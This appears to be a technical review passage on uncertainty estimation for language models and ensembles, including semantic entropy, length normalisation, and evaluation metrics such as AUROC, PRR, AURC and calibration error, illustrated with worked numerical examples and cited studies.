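Reverse mutual information avoids the extra runs because it averages ln(P(y | x) / P_m(y | x)) over the members and over outputs drawn from the ensemble. Each member has already computed a probability for every token of those outputs, so the program only has to save those values. With the per-token average, the ensemble gives "fifteen sixteen" a probability of 0.25. The member that gave it 0.81 contributes ln(0.25/0.81) = −1.18, and the member that gave it 0.01 contributes ln(0.25/0.01) = 3.22, so the average is 1.02 nats.

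The table lists which estimates become exact with unlimited random samples.

| Quantity | Joint-sequence estimate | Sum of per-token values |
|---|---|---|
| Total entropy | Exact, from the ensemble's outputs | Exact |
| Disagreement | Exact, but needs outputs from each member | Not exact |
| Expected pairwise KL | Exact, but needs outputs from each member | Not exact |
| Reverse mutual information | Exact, from the ensemble's outputs | Exact |

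The per-token sum of disagreement is an inexact estimate, but it can still rank outputs well, and Malinin and Gales use it in their experiments. If it performs poorly, the cause may be the approximation rather than disagreement itself.

### Length normalisation

Adding tokens lowers an output's probability, so long outputs tend to score as more uncertain than short ones even when each token is nearly certain. Most researchers correct for this by dividing −ln P(y | x), or the sum of per-token values, by the number of tokens. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) defines perplexity, another common score, as the exponential of the average −ln P per token, so perplexity ranks outputs in the same order as that average.

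This can hide a single doubtful word. For example, a fluent 40-token sentence might have 39 tokens with a probability of 0.98 and a person's name with a probability of 0.1, while a five-token sentence has a probability of 0.9 for each token.

| | Long sentence with doubtful name | Short sentence |
|---|---|---|
| −ln P, whole sentence | 3.09 | 0.53 |
| −ln P, per token | 0.077 | 0.105 |
| Chance of at least one wrong token | 95% | 41% |
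| Expected share of wrong tokens | 4% | 10% |

In the last two rows, we assume the probabilities are accurate. Dividing by length moves the short sentence ahead of the long one, although the long one almost certainly contains an error. A reviewer who needs every name to be right should see the long sentence first. But if the aim is to reduce the word error rate averaged over sentences, dividing by length gives the better order, because the short sentence is worse by that measure.

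This may explain why researchers disagree about normalisation. Malinin and Gales, who measured error by BLEU and word error rate, found that normalisation helped in almost every test. On meeting recordings, using the output's log-probability to choose which transcripts to replace achieved 27% of the best possible gain without normalisation and 67% with it. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, base their theory on whether the whole output matches the most likely one, and they consider normalisation harmful.

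Kuhn and colleagues interpret normalisation as an assumption that a sentence's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. They argue that this assumption suits some tasks better than others. For example, longer answers may be less reliable when the aim is to match a short reference answer exactly.

The one exception Malinin and Gales found resembles the case of the doubtful name. Given French sentences, their English–German translation model copied most of the text with high confidence. They think longer sentences were more likely to contain a token that the model failed to copy, that the ensemble members disagreed sharply about that token, and that dividing by length hid the disagreement.

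One way to detect uncertainty in part of an output is to score that part separately. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva et al., 2025) uses GPT-4 to split generated biographies into single claims and match each claim to its tokens. Each claim's score uses only those tokens, so fluent text elsewhere cannot dilute it. Another option is to take the highest token entropy in a passage instead of the average.

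### Output log-probability and entropy

Total entropy averages over all the outputs the ensemble could produce. The output log-probability score, −ln P(y | x), depends only on the output y that the ensemble produced, and most researchers divide the score by the output's length. Malinin and Gales's joint-sequence estimate of total entropy equals this score when the beam size is one, but the score can rank outputs very differently from total entropy itself.

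Suppose we have two predictions of a single token, only one of which can be correct, the probabilities are right, and the ensemble picks the most likely token.

| Prediction | Total entropy | Output log-probability score | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| One token at 0.6, forty at 0.01 | 2.15 | 0.51 | 40% |

Sorting by entropy puts the safer prediction first in the review queue. That prediction's forty unlikely alternatives contribute 1.84 of its 2.15 nats of entropy, but there is only a 40% chance that one of them is correct. Sorting by the log-probability of the output token correctly puts the riskier prediction first. Malinin and Gales explain that entropy concerns the chance of an error at a given position, while the log-probability concerns the chance that this particular token is wrong. They add that alternatives bring more irrelevant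 information into the entropy score in translation than in speech recognition, because translation is intrinsically more uncertain.

The same reasoning applies to whole outputs. If exactly one output is correct and the probabilities are right, the chance of error is 1 − P(y | x). The unnormalised score −ln P(y | x) rises with this chance, so it gives the best possible ranking of outputs by chance of error. Entropy does not depend on which output the ensemble produces, so it measures the ensemble's uncertainty about the input, which can help detect unusual inputs.

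Aichberger and colleagues derive both scores from one definition of uncertainty, the average penalty a prediction receives once the outcome is known. If the penalty is −ln P(y | x), the average for a single model is its entropy. If the penalty is zero when the outcome is the model's most likely output and one otherwise, the average is one minus the probability of that output. Using that probability as a score therefore has as much theoretical support as using entropy, at least for a model whose probabilities are right.

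Finding the most likely output is hard, however, because it again requires searching K^L possibilities. Aichberger and colleagues approximate it by greedy decoding, which always takes the likeliest next token but can miss a likelier output. For example, if the two likeliest first tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and their best continuations have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, greedy decoding finds an output with probability 0.15 and misses one with probability 0.36. They nevertheless report that the greedy output's log-probability matches or beats methods that need many samples, across a range of models and tasks.

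### Semantic entropy

None of these scores distinguishes a change of wording from a change of meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to do this. They sample several answers from a language model, group the answers that mean the same thing, add up the probabilities within each group, and compute the entropy over the groups.

In their example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The ordinary entropy is 0.94 nats. Grouping the first two answers, which share a meaning, gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. If the second answer were "Rome", the entropy would stay at 0.94 nats after grouping.

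A smaller language model decides whether two answers belong together by checking whether each implies the other, given the question. The check includes the question because "Paris" alone implies nothing about France. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found the check 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% accurate on CoQA, which has questions about a supplied passage. With ten samples per question, the answering model's samples had an average of 3.9 distinct meanings on TriviaQA questions it got wrong, against 1.9 on those it got right.

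Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, changed how the entropy is estimated. Kuhn and colleagues' formula gives each group found among the samples equal weight when averaging −ln P. In the Paris example, this would give 1.20 nats instead of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues weight each group by its probability, after rescaling the probabilities to sum to one because length normalisation can push the total above one. They also offer a discrete version that uses the share of samples in each group instead of model probabilities, so it works for models that return only text. If seven of ten answers have one meaning, two have another and one has a third, the discrete semantic entropy is 0.80 nats. This version performed about as well as the one that uses probabilities.

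Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task, covering trivia, biology, general knowledge and arithmetic word problems. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, and ordinary length-normalised entropy averaged 0.691.

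The grouping can fail. For example, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. The method also misses errors the model makes consistently, because ten samples with the same wrong meaning have a semantic entropy of zero.

Longer texts need more preparation because two accurate biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into claims, have a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compute semantic entropy over new answers to those questions.

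### Semantic entropy in later comparisons

Vashurin and colleagues compared it with simpler scores on question answering, arithmetic, translation and summarisation, using two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. The table shows part of their results by output length, on a scale where 0 means the score orders outputs by quality no better than chance and 1 means it orders them perfectly. They rated quality by automatically comparing outputs with reference answers.

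| Score | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability, whole output | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Average token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Sampled sequence entropy | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Similarity among samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

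Semantic entropy does better than ordinary sampled entropy in all four columns, but the output's own probability does better on very short answers and takes a fraction of the compute. Length may not be the cause of this difference, since the tasks differ too. Very short outputs include multiple-choice letters, which can't be reworded, and long ones include worked arithmetic and translations.

The score in the last row measures how similar each sampled answer is to the others instead of sorting answers into groups. It does at least as well as semantic entropy throughout, perhaps because answers such as "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as partly alike.

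Ou and colleagues found a similar order in 2026 when they ranked 16 methods by average performance on seven metrics, using models that answered without written reasoning. Two scores based on similarity among samples came first, followed by the probability of the output. The methods can differ little in how well they order answers. With their smallest Qwen3 model on TriviaQA, semantic entropy and the similarity score Deg both had an AUROC of 0.70, and the output's probability had 0.68. Deg was better calibrated than semantic entropy in that test, but calibration does not affect the order of a review queue. Semantic entropy therefore remains a reasonable score for longer answers, though it is no longer the best available. For short answers, the output's probability is a strong alternative that takes much less computation.

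### Why one model gives no disagreement

Semantic entropy is high when sampled answers contradict one another, but it does not measure disagreement between ensemble members. Kuhn and colleagues and Farquhar and colleagues draw every sample from one model, and Farquhar and colleagues vary only the random seed. A single model is an ensemble of one, and its mean prediction is that member's prediction, so its disagreement is zero and its total entropy equals its average member entropy. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) accordingly calls semantic entropy "aleatoric semantic uncertainty", which places it with data uncertainty.

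That label fits poorly with what the score detects. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave a different answer each time it was asked what the protein STARD10 does. The question has a definite answer that the model did not know, so a better model would remove the uncertainty. Much of an ensemble member's entropy can come from how little it has learned, as in Wimmer and colleagues' image experiments. Disagreement subtracts the members' average entropy, so it would discard this signal of error.

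To measure semantic disagreement among several models, one would pool their answers, group them by meaning, compute the entropy over groups, and subtract the average semantic entropy of the individual models. If one model always answers "Paris" and another always answers "Rome", each has a semantic entropy of zero, and the pooled answers have a semantic entropy of 0.693 nats, all of it due to disagreement. If the second model always answers "It's Paris" instead, disagreement between the exact texts is still 0.693 nats, but semantic disagreement is zero.

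## How to test whether a score tracks errors

A score tracks errors if outputs with high scores are wrong more often than outputs with low scores. The same procedure tests total entropy, disagreement or any other score:

1. Collect inputs that played no part in training the ensemble or choosing the score's settings. Run the ensemble and freeze its outputs.
2. Label each output right or wrong without looking at its scores.
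3. Compute every score for every output.
4. Sort the outputs by one score and divide them into bins of equal size.
5. Plot the error rate in each bin with a confidence interval, then repeat for the next score.

Holding the outputs fixed ensures that every score is tested against the same errors. Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, note that a new decision rule can make an ensemble more accurate but its review queue less useful. They therefore keep the ensemble's answers the same and change only the score used to rank them.

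The intervals are often wider than people expect. If 1,000 outputs are split into ten bins of 100, a bin with 20 errors has a 95% interval from 13% to 29% by Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions. A bin with no errors has an interval from 0% to 4%.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests whether compressed copies of a small language model disagree when the model is wrong. It groups questions into three bins by confidence. The error rate was 29.5% in the most confident third, 56.2% in the middle third and 65.8% in the least confident third. Confidence therefore separates the top third from the middle third much better than it separates the middle from the bottom, which a single summary number would not show.

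### Ten outputs with three errors

Suppose an ensemble produces ten outputs, three of them wrong. When the outputs are ranked from most to least uncertain, the errors fall at ranks 1, 2 and 5 under score A, and at ranks 1, 6 and 9 under score B. The table compares the two scores using common summary statistics.

| Summary | Score A | Score B | Random order (average) | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
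| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Area under precision–recall curve | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Prediction rejection ratio | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.287 | 0.300 | 0.065 |
| Errors caught by reviewing 20% | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.6 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

**AUROC.** There are 3 × 7 = 21 ways to pair a wrong output with a correct one. Score A ranks the wrong output as more uncertain in 7 + 7 + 5 = 19 of these pairs, so its AUROC is 19/21. Score B does so in 7 + 3 + 1 = 11 pairs, so its AUROC is 11/21. Ten outputs are far too few for a real test, but three errors can occupy ten ranks in 120 ways. Half of these give an AUROC at least as high as score B's, and only 4 give one at least as high as score A's.

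AUROC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes it easy to compare across datasets, but it doesn't show how many correct outputs a reviewer must check to find each error. For example, a threshold might flag 80% of errors and 10% of correct outputs. If 30% of all outputs are wrong, 77% of the flagged outputs are errors, but with the same AUROC and only 1% of outputs wrong, that share falls to 7%.

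**Area under the precision–recall curve.** Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of all errors that the threshold flags. The area can be estimated by averaging the precision at each error's rank. For score A this is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/5)/3 = 0.87. In a large sample, a random order gives an area equal to the error rate, so any reported area should come with the error rate. With only ten outputs, a random order averages 0.45 even though the error rate is 0.30. Malinin and Gales measured 35% for total entropy on tokens from clean audiobook recordings, where chance was 3.8%, and 72% on tokens from meetings, where chance was 41.2%. The audiobook area is about nine times chance, compared with less than twice chance for the meetings.

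**Prediction rejection ratio (PRR).** Malinin and Gales replace outputs with correct ones, starting from the most uncertain, and plot the remaining error against the share replaced. A random order gives a straight line on average, and a perfect order gives the fastest possible fall. Then

PRR = (area between the random line and the score's curve) / (area between the random line and the perfect curve).

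For score A this is 0.085/0.105 = 17/21, and for score B it is 0.005/0.105 = 1/21. If every output is simply right or wrong, PRR always equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so reporting both adds nothing. This follows from a formula in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). For accuracy a, the area under the curve of remaining errors is

(1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2,

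which changes in a straight line as AUROC changes.

PRR is more useful than AUROC when some errors are worse than others. Computing AUROC for translations requires a cut-off, in BLEU or another quality score, below which a translation counts as wrong, and Vashurin and colleagues call the choices in the literature "quite arbitrary". PRR needs no cut-off, but it doesn't show how much improvement was possible. In Malinin and Gales's speech tests on audiobooks, most transcripts were nearly perfect and a few were very bad, so rejecting the worst first would quickly remove most of the error. Their translations had BLEU scores spread across the whole range, and even rejecting the worst first was not much better than rejecting at random. The same PRR would therefore mean a smaller gain in translation than in speech recognition.

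Two versions of PRR are in use. Vashurin and colleagues drop rejected outputs from the average instead of replacing them with correct ones. This raises score A's PRR from 0.81 to 0.87.

**Risk–coverage curve and AURC.** The risk–coverage curve suits a system that withholds its most uncertain outputs. Coverage is the share of outputs that the system releases, and risk is the error rate among those. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) recommends the curve because it shows what share of answers must be withheld to reach each error rate, which the ROC curve behind AUROC does not show. The paper also proves that, at equal accuracy, one score has the better ROC curve at every point if and only if it has the better risk–coverage curve at every point. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can rank the two scores differently.

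AUROC and AURC can differ because AURC gives extra weight to confident errors. Moving score B's last error from rank 9 to rank 10 lowers its AUROC by 1/21 and raises its AURC by 0.100. Moving its first error from rank 1 to rank 2 has the same effect on AUROC but raises AURC by only 0.011. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) writes AURC as a weighted error rate in which an error with higher confidence than a share G of all outputs has weight −ln(1 − G). The weight is 0.69 at the median and 4.6 at the 99th percentile. *Overcoming Common Flaws* describes this weighting as excessive and proposes the area in its formula above instead. The weighting is reasonable for a system that will release only a few of its safest answers, but not for one that will release nearly all of them.

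AURC also rises with the error rate, so a lower AURC on different outputs may reflect only a more accurate model.

**Errors caught at a fixed budget.** This is the most direct measure for a review queue. A reviewer who checks two of the ten outputs catches two errors with score A and one with score B. Two checks can catch at most two of the three errors, so score A is perfect at this budget. At a 10% budget, the reviewer catches one error with either score. Plotting the share of errors caught over a range of budgets is therefore useful unless the budget is already fixed.

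### Ranking and calibration

All of these summaries depend only on how the score ranks the outputs. Calibration is a separate property. When a calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to its answers, 80% of them are correct. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right is calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5 and can't help anyone choose which answers to review. Halving every confidence value makes a calibrated model miscalibrated but leaves the ranking unchanged.

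Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Sort outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

The score that ranks outputs best may not be the best calibrated. In one of Ou and colleagues' tests, perplexity had a higher AUROC than the probability of the whole output (0.710 against 0.676) but a worse ECE (0.739 against 0.524). Perplexity is not a probability, so its ECE depends on how one rescales it to between 0 and 1.

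Entropy and disagreement need a similar conversion to be read as probabilities of error. Vashurin and colleagues compare two ways to learn this conversion from labelled examples. The first assigns each output the average quality of its bin, which is simple but can change the order of the outputs. The second, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never changes direction and gives calibrated values while keeping the order.

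Temperature scaling, another common correction, divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) reports that it improved the calibration of a medical image model without changing the ranking. Temperature scaling never changes the ranking by entropy when predictions have only two options, but it can when the vocabulary is large. The earlier prediction that gives one token 0.6 and forty others 0.01 each has an entropy of 2.15 nats, against 0.69 for an even split between two tokens. At a temperature of 0.5, the first figure falls to 0.10 and the second stays at 0.69, so the order reverses.

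### Entropy calibration

A language model's average uncertainty can also be too high or too low. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compare two averages of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to a text. The average over texts the model generates is its entropy, and the average over texts people wrote is its log loss. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal.

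A model is entropy-calibrated if its average entropy equals its average log loss on human text. Suppose the next word in human text is "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.99 has an entropy of 0.06 nats and a log loss of 0.47, so it is overconfident. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an entropy of 0.61 and a log loss of 0.44, so it is underconfident. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an entropy and a log loss of 0.69, so it passes the test despite having learned nothing. Entropy calibration checks only averages, so it cannot show whether high-entropy outputs are more likely to be wrong than low-entropy ones.

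Cao and colleagues tested four families of models, with roughly half a billion to 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 texts for up to 1,024 tokens. Log loss per token on the human texts stayed flat or fell slightly as the texts went on, but entropy per token in the models' own continuations kept rising. They attribute the rise to a model sometimes generating a rare token, predicting poorly what should follow it, and then using the result as input.

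On ordinary text, the calibration error shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has an error only 11% smaller. For code the exponent was about −0.3, so a tenfold increase in size halves the error. Sampling at a lower temperature and training the models to follow instructions both reduced entropy but raised log loss. The largest of the instruction-trained models ended up with too little entropy.

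The same entropy may indicate a different chance of error at token 50 than at token 1,000, and a threshold set for a base model may not suit its instruction-tuned version. Entropy rises with output length, and Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which generation errors increased along with entropy. Subtracting the average entropy at each position could therefore remove a real warning of error.

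### Does disagreement add anything to entropy?

Disagreement can have a lower AUROC than total entropy and still improve a ranking that uses both. To test this, label a set of outputs and use part of it to fit a logistic regression that predicts errors from total entropy H alone. Then fit another that also includes disagreement D:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bH + cD,

where p is the predicted chance of error. Score the remaining outputs with both regressions and compare their AUROC or the errors they catch at the review budget.

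Total entropy H is the sum of average member entropy A and disagreement D, so bH + cD = bA + (b + c)D. If c is zero, A and D deserve equal weight and total entropy is the right combination. If c is positive, a nat of disagreement is a stronger sign of error than a nat of average member entropy. If c equals −b, disagreement is irrelevant and the best ranking uses average member entropy alone. Disagreement alone is the best choice only if b is zero and c is positive.

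If a straight line fits the effect of entropy poorly, disagreement could appear to help by compensating for the poor fit. Using bins or a curve in H in the first regression is safer. Entropy and disagreement are often so closely correlated that their individual coefficients are unstable, in which case performance on held-out outputs is a better guide than the coefficients.

A paired bootstrap shows whether one score's higher AUROC could be due to the choice of test outputs. It samples the held-out outputs with replacement, keeping the sample the same size as the original set, and calculates the difference between the two scores' AUROCs on that sample. After a few thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the differences gives an approximate confidence interval. Using the same sample for both scores cancels much of the random variation they share. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen*, the entropy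 from one run of the model had an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.856 from averaging ten runs with small random changes. The paired interval for the difference was −0.002 to 0.017, so the extra runs brought no detectable benefit. When several outputs answer the same question, the bootstrap should sample whole questions, because those outputs are not independent.

*One Model, Two Precisions* applies the added-value test to the compressed copies, using regressions on three confidence measures with and without four disagreement measures. Disagreement between the copies added little, and its rank correlation with entropy was 0.832. A score based on changing the order of the answer options added more, and its correlation with entropy was only 0.472. Within the most confident third of questions, this score had an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy.

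*Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) ran one model forty times under random masks and treated the runs as an ensemble. On two question-answering datasets, ordinary mutual information did not beat entropy. A version that gives more weight to differences in meaning beat entropy by 0.046 PRR on one dataset (interval 0.004 to 0.089) and by 0.093 on the other (0.032 to 0.156). It also added information about errors beyond what output probability and entropy provided. When this version and entropy flagged equal numbers of outputs on one dataset, each caught about the same number of errors that the other missed, so the gain did not come from a special class of errors that entropy cannot detect.

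Bernardino and Aparicio study the question in a simulated two-class task. The ensemble members share some uncertainty about each case, and each member also adds noise that varies in size from case to case. At a 10% review budget, disagreement alone caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than total entropy. A regression on entropy and the spread of the members' raw scores improved little on entropy alone, and in several settings it did slightly worse.

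Their proof suggests why adding members to an ensemble may not make disagreement a better signal of error. A larger ensemble measures the spread more accurately, which makes noisy cases easier to recognise. But averaging over more members also cancels more of the noise, so those cases are no longer much more likely to be wrong. For one of their settings, with noise three times as large in the noisy cases, their bound implies that knowing the spread can change the estimated chance of error by at most 22 percentage points with three members and 1.3 points with fifty. The proof assumes that the ensemble averages raw scores instead of probabilities, and that the members' shared errors do not depend on the amount of noise. In real ensembles, an unfamiliar input may increase both the spread and the shared error, which could make disagreement more informative.

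### Output length

Answer length can make a useless score appear to track errors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) tested eight uncertainty scores on four question-answering datasets, using four models and seven automatic methods of marking answers. The ranking of the scores changed with the marking method.

One such method, ROUGE-L, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The answer contains the whole reference, but only one of its six words matches, so its ROUGE-L F1 score is 0.29. With the common pass mark of 0.5, this correct answer counts as wrong. An unnormalised log-probability score is also likely to show high uncertainty for this answer because it is long. If it does, the test counts the uncertainty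 score as having detected an error, even though the answer is correct.

Santilli and colleagues included the number of tokens among the uncertainty scores they tested. It was competitive when they marked answers by word overlap or text similarity, but came last when they used language models as judges. Four annotators also marked each of 450 answers, and the model judges agreed with them more closely than the other marking methods did.

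Length can itself predict errors, since a longer answer has more places to go wrong. It is worth reporting the AUROC of length alone and adding length to both regressions in the added-value test. These checks are especially important when disagreement is summed over tokens.

### Noisy labels

Even when marking mistakes have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, they pull AUROC towards 0.5. From Santilli and colleagues' analysis, one can derive

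measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (r + w − 1),

where r is the share of outputs marked right that really are right, and w is the share of those marked wrong that really are wrong.

Mislabelling distorts AUROC most when errors are rare. Imagine 1,000 outputs with 50 errors and a judge that mislabels 10% of outputs at random. The judge marks 140 outputs as wrong, but 95 of these are correct. A score with a true AUROC of 0.90 then has a measured AUROC of 0.63. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a simpler formula, AUROC × (1 − 2q) + q for a mislabelling rate of q, which yields 0.82 here. That formula matches the calculation above only when half of the outputs are wrong.

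Random mistakes of this kind shrink the gaps between scores without changing their expected order, but mistakes that depend on length, wording or style can change that order. A score will look better than it is if the judge tends to accept confident-sounding wrong answers that the score rates as certain, or to reject correct answers with rare words that the score rates as uncertain. It will look worse than it is if the judge tends to accept wrong answers that the score rates as uncertain. BLEU can cause such distortions in translation, where several answers may be valid.

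Tasks with an exact check don't need a judge. Programmers can run tests on generated code, and a short script can verify that a text obeys a rule about its length or vocabulary. When a judge is unavoidable, *Addressing Pitfalls* recommends using several models and prompts as judges, computing AUROC separately for each, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured performance could reach 0.04, as large as many differences in performance between scores. Using four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. Averaging does not remove a bias that all the judges share, so some outputs still need human labels.

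### Tasks of unequal difficulty

Pooling several tasks can produce a high AUROC for a score that doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones within any of them. Suppose one task has 100 easy questions, 10 of them answered wrong, and another has 100 hard questions, 50 of them answered wrong. A score that is 0 for every easy question and 1 for every hard one has an AUROC of 0.5 on each task, since all comparisons between wrong and right answers are ties, but 0.74 on the pooled answers.

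*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) separates the two effects:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups,

where λ is the share of wrong–correct pairs that come from the same group. The groups can be tasks or, if a model attempts each question several times, single questions. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), a score based on token certainty had an AUROC of 0.583 when comparing attempts at the same question and 0.801 when comparing attempts at different questions. About 99% of the pairs involved different questions, so the pooled AUROC was 0.799. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) has a more extreme case. A predictor that knew how hard each task was, but nothing about the attempt it was judging, had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and exactly 0.5 within tasks.

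A pooled result is still relevant to a reviewer whose queue mixes the same tasks in the same proportions, because hard tasks do contain more errors. But which score does better can change with the mix. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) reanalyses 35 scores on 11,019 language-model outputs. In 238 pairs of scores, one score did better both overall and within every task. For 62 of these pairs, the other score did better under some other mix of the same tasks. This can happen because the pooled figure also includes comparisons between outputs from different tasks, where the score that does better within each task may do worse.

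Pooling tasks is a particular problem for total entropy, which is higher in tasks that allow many wordings, whether or not those tasks have more errors. Subtracting average member entropy, which leaves ensemble disagreement, removes part of that difference. A pooled test could therefore favour either score for reasons unrelated to finding errors within a task. Reporting AUROC for each task avoids this. Simulator results should similarly be separated by the number of steps predicted, because error and spread both tend to grow with it.

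### Choosing a score on the test set

An ensemble can produce many scores, since there are several measures of spread, each of which can be computed with or without length normalisation and at various temperatures. If you compare twenty equally good scores and each AUROC has an independent sampling error of 0.02, the one with the highest AUROC will appear about 0.04 better than it is. Related scores have correlated errors, which reduces this bias but does not remove it.

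The choice of marking method can also make a score look better. *Addressing Pitfalls* deliberately picked, for each score, the method that made it look best. Perplexity was among the top three scores in 12.5% of the comparisons with an average over model judges, and in 44% with a hand-picked method. For the log-probability of the least likely token, the share rose from 12.5% to 50%.

To avoid this, researchers can choose the score, its settings and the marking method on one set of labelled outputs and report the result on another, unused set. The added-value regression needs the same separation. If one test set has to serve both purposes, the bootstrap should repeat the whole selection on each resample and measure the chosen score on the outputs left out of that resample.

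## Ranking errors on familiar inputs

When inputs resemble the training data, total entropy usually ranks errors slightly better than disagreement does, and the probability of the output often ranks them better than either. The theoretical case for total entropy depends on a stricter kind of calibration than the usual one.

### The calibration argument

Suppose exactly one token is correct, and the ensemble picks the token with the highest probability in the mean prediction. Call that probability p̄_max. Suppose also that the mean prediction is calibrated given everything the ensemble reports. This means that if we collect all the cases in which the members return one particular set of distributions, the ensemble's choice is right in a share p̄_max of them. The chance of error is then

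1 − p̄_max,

however much the members disagree. Someone who knows p̄_max learns nothing more about errors from disagreement. With two possible tokens, total entropy rises whenever p̄_max falls, so it gives the same order, and no other score can do better on average.

For example, two members at 0.80 and 0.80 have the same mean as two at 0.62 and 0.98, so under this assumption the ensemble is wrong 20% of the time in both cases. If both members are at 0.55, it is wrong 45% of the time. Total entropy ranks the pair at 0.55 first for review. Disagreement ranks the pair at 0.62 and 0.98 first, with a score of 0.119 nats, and gives the pair at 0.55 a score of zero.

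Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, prove a more general version. They consider a system that withholds its most uncertain outputs, and average the loss on the released outputs over every possible number of releases. An output released early is included for nearly every number of releases, so the expected average is lowest when the system releases outputs in order of increasing expected loss.

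The best score therefore depends on the loss. If the loss is one for a wrong output and zero for a right one, the expected loss under the mean prediction is 1 − p̄_max. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, the expected loss is total entropy. So total entropy is the ideal score for log loss, but with more than two options it only approximates the ideal score for counting errors. Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on forest cover type data, and found that the ranking worked best when the score matched the loss.

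The score 1 − p̄_max is the sum of two parts, the second of which measures disagreement. The first is the average of 1 − p_max across the members. The second is the average gap between each member's highest token probability and the probability it gives the ensemble's top token. Suppose there are two possible tokens. If two members give one of them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.30, the score is 0.355, with 0.155 from the first part and 0.20 from the second. If they give it 0.99 and 0.70, the second part is zero because both rank the same token first, but ordinary disagreement is still 0.098 nats.

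The ranking works even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as the chance of error falls as p̄_max rises and follows the same curve whether or not the members agree.

### When disagreement can add information

Ordinary calibration only requires the ensemble to be right 80% of the time, on average, across all cases where p̄_max is 0.8, so disagreement can still help rank errors within those cases. For example, an ensemble might make 200 two-option predictions, all with p̄_max at 0.8. It is right on 90 of the 100 where its members agree closely and on 70 of the 100 where they differ. That makes 160 of 200, or 80%, so the ensemble is calibrated in the ordinary sense. Total entropy is 0.500 nats for every prediction, so its AUROC is 0.5, while disagreement has an AUROC of 0.66.

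There is a limit to how much disagreement can add. For a calibrated prediction q of the next token Y from the context X, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use the identity

average entropy of q = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q).

The first term is the uncertainty that would remain even with a perfect predictor. The second is the information about the next token that is in the context but not captured by the prediction. A fixed ensemble computes its disagreement from the context, so disagreement can add at most this much information about the next token. If a predictor already captures nearly all the relevant information in familiar inputs, disagreement can add little on those inputs.

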